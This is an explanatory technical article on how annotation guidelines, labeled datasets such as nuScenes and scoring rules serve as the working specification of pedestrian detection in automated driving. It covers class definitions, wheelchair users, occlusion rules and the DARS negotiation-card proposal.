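# Annotation guidelines and labeled data as the specification of machine perception

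## Why perception is specified by labels

Machine perception turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of what is there, for example a pedestrian at the curb or a cyclist ahead. Engineers usually train such a system on examples instead of programming it by hand. Annotators, or labelers, mark the objects in large numbers of images, following written and pictured instructions called an annotation guideline, and a model learns from the marked images to produce similar marks on new ones. Each mark is a label, and a label that engineers use to train or score a model is a reference label. If an annotator draws a box around a woman on a crossing and engineers compare the model's box with it, the annotator's box is the reference label. Many people in the field call reference labels "ground truth", a term that can overstate their authority.

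Engineers usually write a specification of what a component must do before anyone builds it, and others check the result against that specification. Nobody has written one for "pedestrian", which would need a rule that determines whether any possible image shows one. A driving system's working definition of a pedestrian comes instead from the instructions that labelers received and the labels they produced.

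### What a specification does in ordinary software

A specification states what a component must output for every input in its intended use. The usual way of writing one goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation P {Q} R: if condition P holds before program Q starts, condition R will hold when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. His worked example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r, all of them whole numbers from zero upward. The postcondition has two clauses:

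x = r + y × q, and r < y.

For x = 17 and y = 5, only q = 3 with r = 2 satisfies both conditions. This one-line specification covers infinitely many divisions, and a reader can check any answer against it without knowing how the program works. But Hoare's notation doesn't guarantee that the program finishes, and when y = 0 this one subtracts zero forever. A careful author would add the precondition y > 0.

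Removing the clause r < y makes the specification partial. It still rules out most answers, but for 17 and 5 it allows q = 2 with r = 7, q = 1 with r = 12, and q = 0 with r = 17 as well as the right answer. A partial specification constrains every input-output pair but does not determine the output for every input.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, applied this form to trained components. They write the component as a function F and require that, for every input I that meets the precondition, the pair (I, F(I)) meets the postcondition. They were working with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, under which engineers break safety requirements, each traceable to a need and checkable, down to the level of single software components. They assessed which of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods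 remain usable without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half of each group becomes unusable, even if engineers can read and understand the implementation. This figure is rough because it rests on the two researchers' judgment of which methods are usable, but it would be hard to argue that the loss is small.

### Where "pedestrian" breaks the form

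Salay and Czarnecki hold that engineers can specify and program the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), radar and signal processing. That is perhaps generous, since somebody still has to decide whether drifting steam and plastic bags count as obstacles, but the decision depends on size and solidity, which instruments can measure. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no comparable basis in measurement. Detecting obstacles is enough for steering around things and errs on the safe side, but a planner that has to predict movement also needs to identify which obstacles are pedestrians, because they may step off the curb.

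A natural way to define a class such as "pedestrian" is by conditions. A sufficient condition guarantees membership, and a necessary condition is one that every member meets. Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet. They concede that each holds only "with high likelihood". A shop-window mannequin, for example, can meet the sufficient condition without being a pedestrian.

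Suppose a person detector is specified by two rules. Every complete standing figure counts as a person, and anything that counts as a person must be under 8 feet tall. These rules wrongly count mannequins as people, but the larger problem is that they don't determine an answer for anything under 8 feet tall that isn't a complete standing figure. That includes fire hydrants, but also people in wheelchairs, people with one arm, and people whose heads are hidden behind other objects. A classifier that answers "yes" only to complete standing figures satisfies both rules and misses every wheelchair user on the road.

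Another useful constraint is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. For example, if the image shifts one pixel to the right, a pedestrian must still be classified as a pedestrian, so F(g(I)) = F(I), where g is the shift. Salay and Czarnecki mention snow, season and lighting as further candidates. Engineers can test for invariants, but a classifier that answers "no" to every image satisfies all of them, because they only require its answers to be consistent with one another.

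Even a far better list of conditions would contain words that need definitions. Salay and Czarnecki write their sufficient condition in formal logic, as a statement that the image contains distinct parts for which Leg, Arm, Torso and Head are true. They then point out that nobody can evaluate the formula on actual pixels, because "Leg" is as undefined in pixels as "pedestrian" is. They call this the grounding problem, after a related puzzle in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. Hoare's r < y does not have this problem, because a computer can compare two numbers directly. An engineer who tried to define a leg by its edges and proportions would soon have to define long coats as well, since they cover legs.

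A specification could instead use a language closer to the image, such as a jointed wire-frame figure that software can try to fit onto the pixels. Salay and Czarnecki point to one such detector, the deformable part model, which looks for body parts in a flexible arrangement. But its parameters are partly learned from examples, so the specification still depends on them. A trained network cannot supply the missing definition, even though it returns an answer for every image, because its answers would always count as correct when judged against themselves.

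This observation predates the current generation of networks. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, writing as engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, distinguished two ways a description of the world can fall short. An airbag controller's description is complete but too simple, because it defines an accident as an acceleration above some threshold. Every input has a defined response, but the response is sometimes wrong, as when a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash, set off the airbag and caused an accident. Object recognition, by contrast, is "underspecified". Since no one can describe all objects and their classes, developers identify some discriminating factors and then supply classified samples. Even thousands of hours of driving video specify nothing about inputs outside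 the samples. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude, "Only the sample data serve as a partial specification", using "specification" more loosely than Salay and Czarnecki, who deny that a training set can replace one.

Salay and Czarnecki credit Spanfelner and colleagues with the point that perception may resist complete specification. They cite a psychology review, Rouder and Ratcliff's *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (2006), for the claim that human categories need examples as well as rules. The review found that people sort things by rule when the things are easy to confuse and by remembered examples when they are distinct, and that the experiments support neither a rule-based nor an example-based theory alone. People's ability to spot pedestrians is therefore no sign that they follow a rule an engineer could extract and write down, though a rule for "pedestrian"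 may still exist.

### Four things in place of a definition

Developers instead use a list of classes, an annotation guideline, the labels themselves, and a scoring rule that determines when a model's output counts as correct. Changing any of these changes what "pedestrian" means for the system. The public dataset *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) uses all four. It consists of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, released with the class list, the annotators' instructions and the scoring code.

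A labeled dataset might contain an image of a wet intersection where an adult is crossing and a man in a wheelchair waits at the curb. A child stands behind a parked van, with only some hair and one shoulder showing.

The class list has 23 entries, including separate classes for adults, children, construction workers, police officers, wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices. Our three people therefore fall into three classes. The robotaxi company Waymo uses only three classes for the boxes on its camera images (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists), so the man in the wheelchair would have to be labeled a pedestrian or left unlabeled. The carmaker does not necessarily choose the classes. Scale AI, the labeling company that worked on nuScenes with the automotive supplier Aptiv, says its contribution included the choice of classes and the instructions for labelers. *nuScenes Revisited*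 (2025) still describes the dataset by the same 23 classes.

The next step is the guideline, or annotation instruction, which the documentation of Kognic, another labeling company, calls "a specification of what you want to be annotated." Kognic's example is that the boxes around cars should leave out the side mirrors. A bounding box is a rectangle, or a cuboid in 3D, that marks an object's position and size, such as the smallest upright rectangle around the crossing adult. The guideline determines whether the child gets a box and, if so, whether it covers only the visible shoulder or the whole estimated body. In nuScenes, annotators mark an object if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it, so if the van blocks every beam, the dataset has no label for the child. They also do not mark individual bicycles in a bicycle rack.

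The annotators then label the adult with a category, attributes for visibility, activity and pose, and a cuboid defined by seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for the direction it faces. The model learns from these labels without access to the guideline. Developers can still change the definition at this stage. To train one camera-only baseline, Caesar and colleagues dropped every object less than 40 percent visible, which would remove the child from the training data even if a stray laser beam had hit her and she had been labeled.

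The choice of images matters as much as the labels on them. A driving system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as "divided highways, daylight, no snow, up to 100 km/h". The nuScenes team chose its routes to cover sun, rain and cloud, so the dataset has no labeled pedestrians in snowstorms. A model trained on those labels has to extrapolate if the car's domain includes snow.

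Scoring, the last step, also changes which labels count. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the benchmark merges similar classes and discards those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, leaving 10. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers become "pedestrian", while wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices become "void". A data card for nuScenes lists 208,240 boxes for adults, 2,066 for children and 503 for wheelchairs. Children are also far below the cutoff, but they still count because the benchmark treats them as similar to adults. It does not do the same for wheelchair users, whom the rule about two legs and a standing posture also left out, so a detector can miss all of them without lowering its score.

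For the people who remain, the scoring rule has to decide when a detected box matches a labeled one. The common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes that overlap by half have an IoU of one third. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. If a detected car's footprint, 4.5 meters long, is off by 0.7 meters along its length, the IoU is still 0.73. If a pedestrian's footprint of 0.6 by 0.6 meters is off by the same amount, the IoU is zero, and the detection counts as a miss. For this reason, among others, Caesar and colleagues match boxes by the distance between their centers on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters.

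Recall is the share of labeled objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that match a label. If there are 10 labeled pedestrians and 8 of the detector's 12 detections match them, recall is 8/10 and precision is 8/12. Argoverse, another driving dataset, counts a second box on the same person as a false positive, which lowers precision. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and engineers trade precision against recall by changing the minimum score a box needs to count as a detection. Average precision, the usual main score, is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

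The supplement's results for PointPillars, a lidar detector from 2019, show how much these choices affect scores. With the same model and labels, its average precision for pedestrians was 49.9 percent when predicted centers had to lie within half a meter of the labeled ones and 66.8 percent when 4 meters was close enough. Its average precision for bicycles rose from about 1 percent to 30 percent when the team counted only boxes on roads and sidewalks, probably because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and half hidden.

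Labels can't determine how much precision and recall a car needs. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and one of them asked whether 100 percent recall would be good enough if precision were only 50 percent. It might be for a system that only slows the car slightly, but with an emergency brake, half of the detections that could trigger it would be false.

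## Turning what the system needs into class definitions

A team that chooses the classes for a perception system has to ask what other components will do with each label. An emergency brake should stop the car for a person in the road and ignore a person on a billboard. It also relies on a prediction of where the person will be a second or two later, and someone on an electric scooter will go much farther in that time than someone on foot. A man pushing his bicycle along the road should be labeled "pedestrian" rather than "cyclist", because he moves at walking speed and the label is used to predict his movement.

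*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make such choices in writing before annotation starts. The carmaker, its suppliers and the annotation company first fill in a negotiation card for a batch of data, which records what the system is for and what they have agreed. They then use the card to derive short rules for the annotators, each with a reference to the entry that justifies it. The card follows a similar one from MLTE, a process for testing machine-learning systems, and the rules follow EARS, a set of sentence patterns that requirements engineers use to avoid vagueness.

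### The negotiation card

The paper's example is an emergency brake for dense city traffic, simplified from a published safety case. The carmaker wants high recall, because missing a person can cause a collision. The supplier's data team wants separate classes for people on foot and people on small vehicles. The outside vendor annotating the images has trouble with reflections and half-hidden people.

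The first of the card's six fields lists the objectives. Missing any road user within 50 meters counts as a safety failure. The field also records that pedestrians and riders are separate classes because the prediction model needs a velocity prior, a speed to assume for people before it has tracked them long enough to measure one. Caesar and colleagues report that in nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 meters per second and moving bicycles 4. At those speeds, a person 2 meters from the car's path reaches it in about 1.5 seconds on foot and half a second by bicycle. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 meters in the first case and 7 in the second.

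The second field describes where the system will operate and which images the annotators must see. At least 10 percent of the sample must be wheelchair users, 15 percent e-scooter users and 5 percent children. At least 10 percent must include glass storefronts, and at least 5 percent of the road users must be more than half hidden. Ordinary driving would not produce such a sample. nuScenes has one wheelchair box for every 414 adult boxes, so a team that accepts this field has to search for wheelchair users. The quotas also need a unit, since 10 percent of images is not the same as 10 percent of people.

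The third field contains legal and ethical limits. Faces and license plates must be blurred before annotators see the images, and all processing must happen on certified servers. Annotators must also flag sensitive scenes, such as accidents, and leave them out of the data. This privacy rule is understandable, but it removes images of the situations that an emergency brake is meant to prevent.

The fourth field contains the class definitions, the tools and the file format. A pedestrian is any live person on foot ("walking, running, standing"), including people pushing a bicycle or scooter. A rider is any person on a bike, e-scooter, skateboard or similar small vehicle. Riders can have a wheelchair attribute.

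These two definitions are short enough for an annotator to remember, and they make clear how to label the man with the bicycle. But they leave out people who are neither on foot nor on a small vehicle, such as someone who has fallen in the road. An annotator who applies the pedestrian definition literally could leave that person unlabeled, although the carmaker's objective clearly covers them. A reader can find this gap by comparing the fourth field with the first, which is a good reason to put both on one card.

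The fifth field sets the tests a delivery must pass. The vendor delivers 1,000 frames a week, and the supplier's quality team audits a tenth of them. The labels must reach more than 99 percent recall for road users and more than 95 percent precision in telling pedestrians from riders. Both figures measure the annotators against a reviewer, so they don't directly measure how many people the trained detector will find.

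An overall recall threshold can also hide poor recall for a small group. Suppose the 100 audited frames contain 500 road users, 50 of them in wheelchairs. The annotators can miss four people and still have recall above 99 percent. If all four are wheelchair users, the batch passes even though the annotators missed 8 percent of that group. The team chose quotas for wheelchair users, children and scooter riders because detectors often miss them, so it would make sense to set a separate recall threshold for each of these groups too.

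In the sixth field, the parties agree that the head of the data team owns the guideline and that nobody else may change it without approval. Each batch carries the version numbers of the card and rules that the annotators followed, and every annotator must retrain after a major new version. If version 1 puts scooter users under "pedestrian" and version 2 puts them under "rider", a training set that mixes the two teaches the model that identical images belong to different classes, and nobody can repair the set without knowing which version each batch followed.

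### From the card to single rules

Every rule in DARS has the same form: when *stimulus*, in *context*, the annotator shall *action*, with *constraint*. The stimulus is what the annotator sees, such as a person in a wheelchair, and the context is the setting, such as a city street. The constraint, which limits how the annotator performs the action, is optional. Each rule also has an identifier, a rationale, an acceptance criterion that a reviewer can check, a trace to the card field it comes from, and an example picture. One rule requires annotators to draw a half-hidden pedestrian's box around the whole estimated body, because the path predictor needs the point where the feet touch the ground.

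Peng and colleagues sort rules into standard, edge-case and exception rules. Standard rules cover ordinary pedestrians and riders, and edge-case rules cover rare or confusing sights that still belong in the data. Exception rules cover images that don't belong there. Annotators flag images with a visible face, images too blurry to recognize a class, and images of rural roads or highways, since the brake is for cities.

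The rule for reflections shows how the parts fit together. Its stimulus is an object that appears on a reflective surface "without a corresponding physical object in the 3D space", its context is a city, and its action is to ignore the object. The rationale is that reflections create ghost targets and cause false braking. The acceptance criterion is that a random audit finds no labels on reflective surfaces. The trace links the rule to the representation plan's quota of glass storefronts.

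Even this careful rule is ambiguous in two places. A shop window may reflect a real woman standing behind the camera. She is a corresponding physical object, so a literal-minded annotator could decide that the rule does not apply and draw a box around her reflection. The rule must mean that nothing physical stands where the image seems to show a person, and an annotator needs lidar or a second camera angle to check that. "Ignore" is also ambiguous. In many datasets, the scoring leaves out ignored areas, so a detection there does not count against the model. The rationale requires the stricter meaning, in which annotators leave the reflection unlabeled and a detector that reports a person there gets a false positive. An annotator who reads the rationale can work out the right answer in both cases, which is the main reason to include one.

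The acceptance criteria need equal care. Peng and colleagues give, as an illustration, an IoU of 0.95 between the annotator's box and the reference. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, a box 2 pixels too wide and otherwise perfect has an IoU of 40/42, or 0.952, and passes. A box 3 pixels too wide has an IoU of 40/43, or 0.93, and fails. The path predictor in the example probably does not need the edges of a coat to that accuracy, so the IoU threshold should be traced to a system requirement of its own.

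### Where a wheelchair user belongs

DARS annotators label a wheelchair user as a rider and add the wheelchair attribute. The rationale is that the person is "technically a rider on a vehicle" but moves more slowly, so the prediction model should have that information.

This seems inconsistent with the card's reason for having two classes, which is that the supplier separated riders from pedestrians because they move at different speeds. If a wheelchair moves at about walking pace, its user belongs with the pedestrians by that reasoning. The definition instead sorts people by whether they sit or stand on something with wheels, then uses an attribute to correct the result. The correction works only if annotators remember to set the attribute and the prediction component uses it.

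The default matters when either of them fails. A wheelchair user moving at 1.3 meters per second takes 2.7 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 meters wide. A prediction model that receives only the label "rider" and assumes 4 meters per second will predict that the lane is clear after 0.9 seconds. A pedestrian default would remove this error but create another for powered wheelchairs that travel faster than a walker, and no wheelchair can step sideways as a pedestrian can, so the "rider" label has some justification. Still, for a brake whose designers say they care about speed, "pedestrian" with a wheelchair attribute looks like the better choice.

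A separate class would avoid the problem. *data card nuScenes* lists one, "human.pedestrian.wheelchair", among several subdivisions of pedestrian. Personal mobility devices and strollers are in the same branch, so nuScenes treats some people as pedestrians whom DARS annotators would label as riders. But a separate class can be too small to train or score, as with wheelchairs, which the nuScenes benchmark drops from scoring. With an attribute on a large class, the person is still scored.

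Leaving a case out of the guidelines is worse than any of these options. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a public dataset of lidar scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit, includes the instructions given to its annotators. It defines a pedestrian as an individual traveling on foot, and neither its definitions nor its instructions mention wheelchairs. An annotator who can't decide whether a wheelchair user is a pedestrian could follow the general rule against labeling unclear objects and draw no box, and the model would then learn to treat the person as part of the background.

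### How other guidelines rule on the same cases

The table compares the DARS example with the Mixed Signals instructions. "No rule" means that annotators have to decide for themselves.

| What the annotator sees | Peng and colleagues | *Mixed Signals* |
|---|---|---|
| Mannequin or poster | Not a pedestrian, since a pedestrian is a live person | No rule |
| Reflection of a person | Not labeled if nothing physical is there | Not labeled |
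| Person inside a car | Fits neither class | Part of the car's box |
| Person on a bicycle | Rider | Part of the bicycle's box |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian | No rule |
| Person pushing a stroller | Pedestrian | One box for both, labeled pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | Rider with wheelchair attribute | No rule |

The word "live" in the DARS definition excludes the shop-window mannequin that met Salay and Czarnecki's condition. But a distant photograph may not show whether a figure is live, because a mannequin and a motionless shop assistant can look alike through glass. Confusing the two matters little for braking as long as both are behind a window. A mannequin that has fallen into the lane is still an obstacle, and a separate obstacle detector can deal with it.

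Whether to label a person on a poster depends on what the system is for. Under Purdue CAM2's *CAM2 Image Labeling Guidelines*, which cover everyday objects such as boats and buses, annotators label objects in pictures and signs if they are photorealistic, but not if they are cartoons. They also label objects in mirrors, and they treat reflections on glass as covering part of the object behind it. These rules suit software that has to recognize what an image depicts, but they would train a car to brake for the people in an advertisement on the side of a bus. A team that wants to save money by adding such a dataset to its own has to check these rules first, because both datasets may have a class called "person" even if their rules differ.

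The Mixed Signals annotators include a vehicle's occupants in its box and do not label them separately, which is enough for software that only has to avoid the vehicle. The DARS definitions label people only if they are on foot or on a small vehicle, so a driver gets no label there either. But the driver will eventually step out into the road, and neither document has a rule for when a person getting out becomes a pedestrian. Such a rule would help a planner that has to leave room for parked cars.

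A project can postpone deciding how to classify people with bicycles. The DARS card requires delivery in OpenLABEL, an annotation exchange format from the automotive standards organization ASAM. According to ASAM, annotators can record objects, areas and relations between objects, such as the relation between a pedestrian and a bicycle. An annotator could mark a person and a bicycle separately and record whether the person is riding or pushing it. Different teams could then derive different classes from the same labels. This takes more work on every image, and the parties still need the definitions on the card because people using the same format can mean different things by the same class name.

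### Classes that no dictionary would recognize

The nuScenes class list has a bicycle class but no cyclist class. According to the documentation of Supervisely, an annotation software company, whether a bicycle has a rider is an attribute, a property that can change while the category stays the same. The label "bicycle" therefore covers both an empty bicycle chained to a post and a person riding one through an intersection. Counting the people in nuScenes by adding up the human classes misses everyone who is cycling.

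This convention is practical for a dataset that tracks objects over time, because the bicycle remains one object with one class while its owner gets on, rides and gets off. Dataset Ninja, a catalog of public datasets, reports that only 22.4 percent of the cycles in nuImages, the companion set of still images, have a rider. A planner therefore needs the attribute, because it would be wrong most of the time if it treated every "bicycle" as a moving person, and wrong about the ones with riders, which are the cases that matter, if it treated them all as parked objects.

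Waymo, by contrast, has a class for cyclists in its box labels and separate classes for bicyclist and bicycle in its segmentation labels, which outline things more finely. The separate classes suit segmentation because an annotator can trace the edge between a leg and a frame, whereas a box around the person would contain most of the bicycle anyway.

Other definitions depart from common usage for less obvious reasons. Purdue CAM2's "bicycle" includes tricycles and unicycles. A class file on the help site of the annotation company Appen defines a rider as someone who is riding something, "especially a car", which would make every driver a rider. nuScenes defines a front even for traffic cones and barriers, because its 3D boxes need a direction. *nuScenes Revisited* explains that the front is the longer side that faces the road the recording car is on. Mixed Signals annotators don't need such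 a rule, because their instructions tell them not to label cones or other objects without a face.

Each of these choices is a labeling convention. Another choice would also have been reasonable, and a model trained on the labels will reproduce whichever one was made. Conventions become a problem when nobody settles them. In Mixed Signals, the published class definitions put electric bicycles under "bicycle", but the annotators' instructions put them under "motorcycle/motorized bike". Mopeds are motorcycles in the definitions and "portable personal mobility vehicles" in the instructions. The instructions also conflict on unclear objects. Under the general rules, annotators should not label them, but the rules for 3D boxes refer to an "unsure" category that is not in the category list. The sections for edge cases and version history are empty. Mixed Signals deserves credit for publishing its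 instructions, since readers could not find such conflicts otherwise.

### Who writes the rules, and how they change

Interviews with people in the automotive industry suggest that loose ends of this kind are normal. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in Sweden. They then discussed the results in a workshop with 25 practitioners, five of whom had been interviewed. The paper by Habibullah and colleagues comes from the same research project and reports the same number of interviews, so the two papers are best read as one body of evidence.

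A supplier in this study described receiving requirements such as "I should never miss a single pedestrian, ever" and having to break them down into something feasible. Interviewees also said that annotators don't know what to do when a guideline leaves something out. When workshop participants voted on which annotation problems mattered most, consistency came first with about five of the 31 votes (16 percent), and pixel precision got none. The vote was small, but the interviews support the result. One interviewee explained that pixel errors are easy to notice, and that the bigger problem is an object labeled as one class in one image and another in the next because hundreds of annotators read the specification differently.

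This is useful advice about where to spend effort when writing class definitions. A box that is 2 pixels too wide is a small error in one label, but an undecided question about e-scooters affects every e-scooter in the dataset, and different annotators will answer it differently.

For *RE for AI in Practice* (RE stands for requirements engineering), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, collecting more than 50 hours of transcripts. In their summary, carmakers and suppliers define the annotation rules with annotators and domain experts, put them into version-controlled guidelines and refine them through feedback. Individual interviewees described a less orderly process. One called it "mostly ad hoc" and said it evolves alongside data collection. Another could not trace which version of the annotations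 had caused which problem. Clients often supply the guideline and the annotation company then rewrites it, so the people who know why a class exists may be two companies away from those who apply it.

Most changes respond to problems. Annotators meet a case that the guideline does not cover, somebody decides how to label it, and the vendor sends finished batches back for correction. One open question was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. The answer matters because a planner might reasonably predict that a road worker will stay in the lane where an ordinary pedestrian would leave it. Problems with rare cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

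The interviewees do not agree on the remedy. One pointed out that a guideline cannot be concise and also cover every detail, and another said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages. DARS partly addresses both complaints because an annotator can look up one short rule at a time, but it does not reduce the number of rules. The interviewees also disagree with the premise that the parties can settle the definitions before work begins. Heyn and colleagues conclude that data specifications develop only through iteration, because teams need to see the data before they know what it lacks. DARS allows for this with weekly calls and version numbers, so the card is best seen as a first draft under change control.

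### Eighteen recurring errors, and a first test of DARS

In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) list 18 recurring annotation errors drawn from interviews with the same participants. They coded about 1,050 passages from the transcripts, identified 64 candidate problems, and dropped those that came up three times or fewer.

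| Dimension | Recurring errors |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Omitted attributes, missing feedback loop, privacy and compliance omissions, omitted edge cases, selection bias, unsynchronized sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class, bounding-box errors, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, errors from bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions, annotators who don't know the purpose, misaligned hand-offs, limited review and logging, lack of shared standards, mismatch between sensors |

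Only some of these, such as a wrong class, are label errors in the strict sense of departing from the guideline in force. Ambiguous instructions and misaligned hand-offs cause errors, and when an instruction is ambiguous it may be impossible to say whether a label is wrong. The level of detail is a matter of class design. One interviewee's team had worked with a class list from the United States that had no trams, so no annotator could have labeled a tram correctly.

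Annotators told one interviewee that they could do better work if they knew what the labels were meant to train. An annotator who knows that the labels are for an emergency braking system can guess that a person lying in the road belongs in the data. The rationale field in a DARS rule gives annotators this information when they need it.

Four industry experts reviewed the list. The one from a carmaker compared it to a catalog of failure modes, which safety engineers use to look for causes after a fault. That supports its usefulness to practitioners, but a review by four people cannot show that the list is complete. The frequency cutoff also favors common problems over rare ones, and rare problems can be serious in safety work.

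Peng and colleagues tested DARS against this list by judging whether the card or the rule template addresses each of 44 root causes behind the 18 errors. By their count, the card addresses 29 causes (66 percent) and the template 18 (about 40 percent), with some addressed by both. DARS addresses at least one cause of each error. Neither document offers a remedy for annotator fatigue.

This analysis was done on paper. No annotators worked with the rules, so there are no labels to compare with those made under an ordinary guideline. Peng and colleagues report positive informal feedback from industry partners, but they acknowledge that their own expectations may have influenced the mapping. Two of them, Saeeda and Eric Knauss, also helped compile the list of errors. The standard for addressing a cause is generous as well. Weak communication counts as addressed because the card has a field for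 feedback channels, though a team can fill in that field and still not talk.

Peng and colleagues infer from the card's higher score that many errors come from poor agreement between the parties rather than careless labeling. The interviews support this, but the score adds little evidence because the list the card was scored against includes missing feedback loops, misaligned hand-offs and a lack of shared standards. The card is meant to get companies to agree on such things, so it was likely to score well. A more informative trial would give two groups of annotators the same images, one group with DARS rules and the other with the company's usual guideline, and count how often the members of each group agreed with each other on a person's class.

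## Writing rules for occluded, cut-off and barely visible objects

A class definition can make it clear that the child behind the parked van is a pedestrian, but an annotator who sees only some hair and a shoulder still has to decide whether and how to label her. She is occluded, meaning that something hides part of her. A person cut off by the edge of the image is truncated. In both cases the guideline has to specify whether to label the person, how far the box extends, how to record the missing part, and whether a detector's score depends on finding the person. Public datasets differ in these choices, often for reasons that suit one use better than another.

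### Whether to label the object at all

PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition in recognizing everyday objects that began in 2005, had a guideline that other projects have copied. Hays's lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, reproduce the 2011 version. Annotators label every object of the listed classes unless they are unsure what it is, it is very small, or less than 10–20 percent of it is visible, "such that you cannot be sure what class it is". The guideline gives the example of a lone tire, which annotators should not label "car" because it could belong to a truck. A face or a foot, however, can only belong to a person.

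The Purdue CAM2 guideline, mostly copied from the 2007 version, has the same 10–20 percent limit but omits the reason for it. The hair and shoulder of the child behind the van are perhaps a tenth of her body, so an annotator who knows only the percentage will skip her. One who also knows the reason will label her, because hair and a shoulder can only belong to a person.

Skipping a person would also teach the detector that the person is background. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) therefore had annotators mark every visible person in more than 47,300 images from 31 European cities, including people who were sitting, lying down or behind glass. Where annotators could not draw a reliable box, they were told to mark an ignore region, an area left out of the scoring. They were to do this for people less than 20 pixels high, for doubtful cases, and for groups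 in which they could not tell individuals apart.

A minimum object height in pixels also sets a maximum distance, which is less for shorter people. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.75 m adult shrinks to 20 pixels at 87.5 m, but a 1.1 m child does so at 55 m. A team that needs to see children as far away as adults has to base the minimum on the child's height.

Braun and colleagues also measured how much labels on half-hidden people improve a detector. They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector at the time, on people at most 40 percent hidden, and again on people up to 80 percent hidden. They report the share of people missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. On test images of people 40 to 80 percent hidden, the extra labels cut this average from 50.8 to 34.2 percent. On people less than 40 percent hidden, it rose from 7.4 to 7.9 percent, a small increase worth accepting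 in an emergency braking system.

The nuScenes minimum of one lidar or radar point has an advantage over "10–20 percent visible" because a computer can apply it without any judgment. But *nuScenes Revisited* acknowledges that the minimum puts camera-only detectors at a disadvantage. Lidar may hit an object that no camera can see, and a camera-only detector is then marked as missing something that was never in its input. Waymo avoids this by labeling camera images and lidar data separately, according to its *Perception* documentation. Human operators link the two boxes where both sensors have the object.

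Guidelines can also use location to decide which objects to label. Hays notes that in Argoverse 2, the successor to the Argoverse driving dataset, the boxes cover everyone within 5 meters of the drivable area. This rule is more useful for planning than any visibility percentage, since a half-hidden person at the curb matters more than a fully visible one on a distant lawn.

### Which extent to draw

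A visible box covers only the part of the object that can be seen, and a full-extent box covers the whole object, with the hidden parts estimated. VOC uses visible boxes, as does Waymo for camera images, while EuroCity Persons uses full-extent boxes. In Caltech Pedestrian, a video dataset with about 250,000 labeled frames recorded from a car, labelers drew both boxes for each occluded person, as described in *Pedestrian Detection*, the paper that introduced the dataset.

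The full-extent box and the visible box can differ greatly. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sees a pedestrian 1.75 m tall who stands 20 m away, and a parked car hides the lower half of the body. Height in the image is focal length times real height divided by distance, so the full-extent box is 1,000 × 1.75 / 20 = 87.5 pixels high and the visible box is 43.75 pixels high. If both boxes are equally wide, their IoU is 0.5.

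Software with only one camera can find the distance from the point where the feet meet the road:

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon.

The feet are 75 pixels below the horizon, which gives a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 75 = 20 m. The lower edge of the visible box is 31.25 pixels below the horizon, so if the software treats that edge as the feet, it calculates 1,000 × 1.5 / 31.25 = 48 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 48 m in 3.5 seconds and 20 m in 1.4 seconds, so the planner's estimate of the time available is more than twice the true figure. Estimating distance from the height of the box does not help much, because a 1.75 m person whose box is 43.75 pixels high would be 40 m away.

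The problem gets worse when the pedestrian steps out. The visible box doubles in height within perhaps half a second, and the estimated distance falls from 48 m to 20 m, so a tracker computes that the person moved toward the car at about 200 km/h. Full-extent boxes avoid this because they hardly change as the legs come into view. Braun and colleagues give tracking as a reason for estimating the full extent, and Peng and colleagues' example rule for half-hidden pedestrians exists because the path predictor needs the position of the feet.

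With visible boxes, annotators don't have to guess. Two annotators can both find the edge where the coat disappears behind the hood, but they may put the hidden feet in different places. That disagreement matters more at longer distances. At 20 m, placing the feet 5 pixels too low or too high gives an estimated distance of 18.8 m or 21.4 m, which is probably accurate enough for a planner. At 60 m, the feet are only 25 pixels below the horizon, and the same error gives 50 m or 75 m. Full-extent boxes also make odd training data, since half the pixels in our pedestrian's box show a car.

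Annotators should therefore agree more on visible boxes, but the edge they agree on would lead a planner to place the person at 48 m. A high agreement score shows that people can follow a rule, but it doesn't measure whether the rule gives the planner what it needs.

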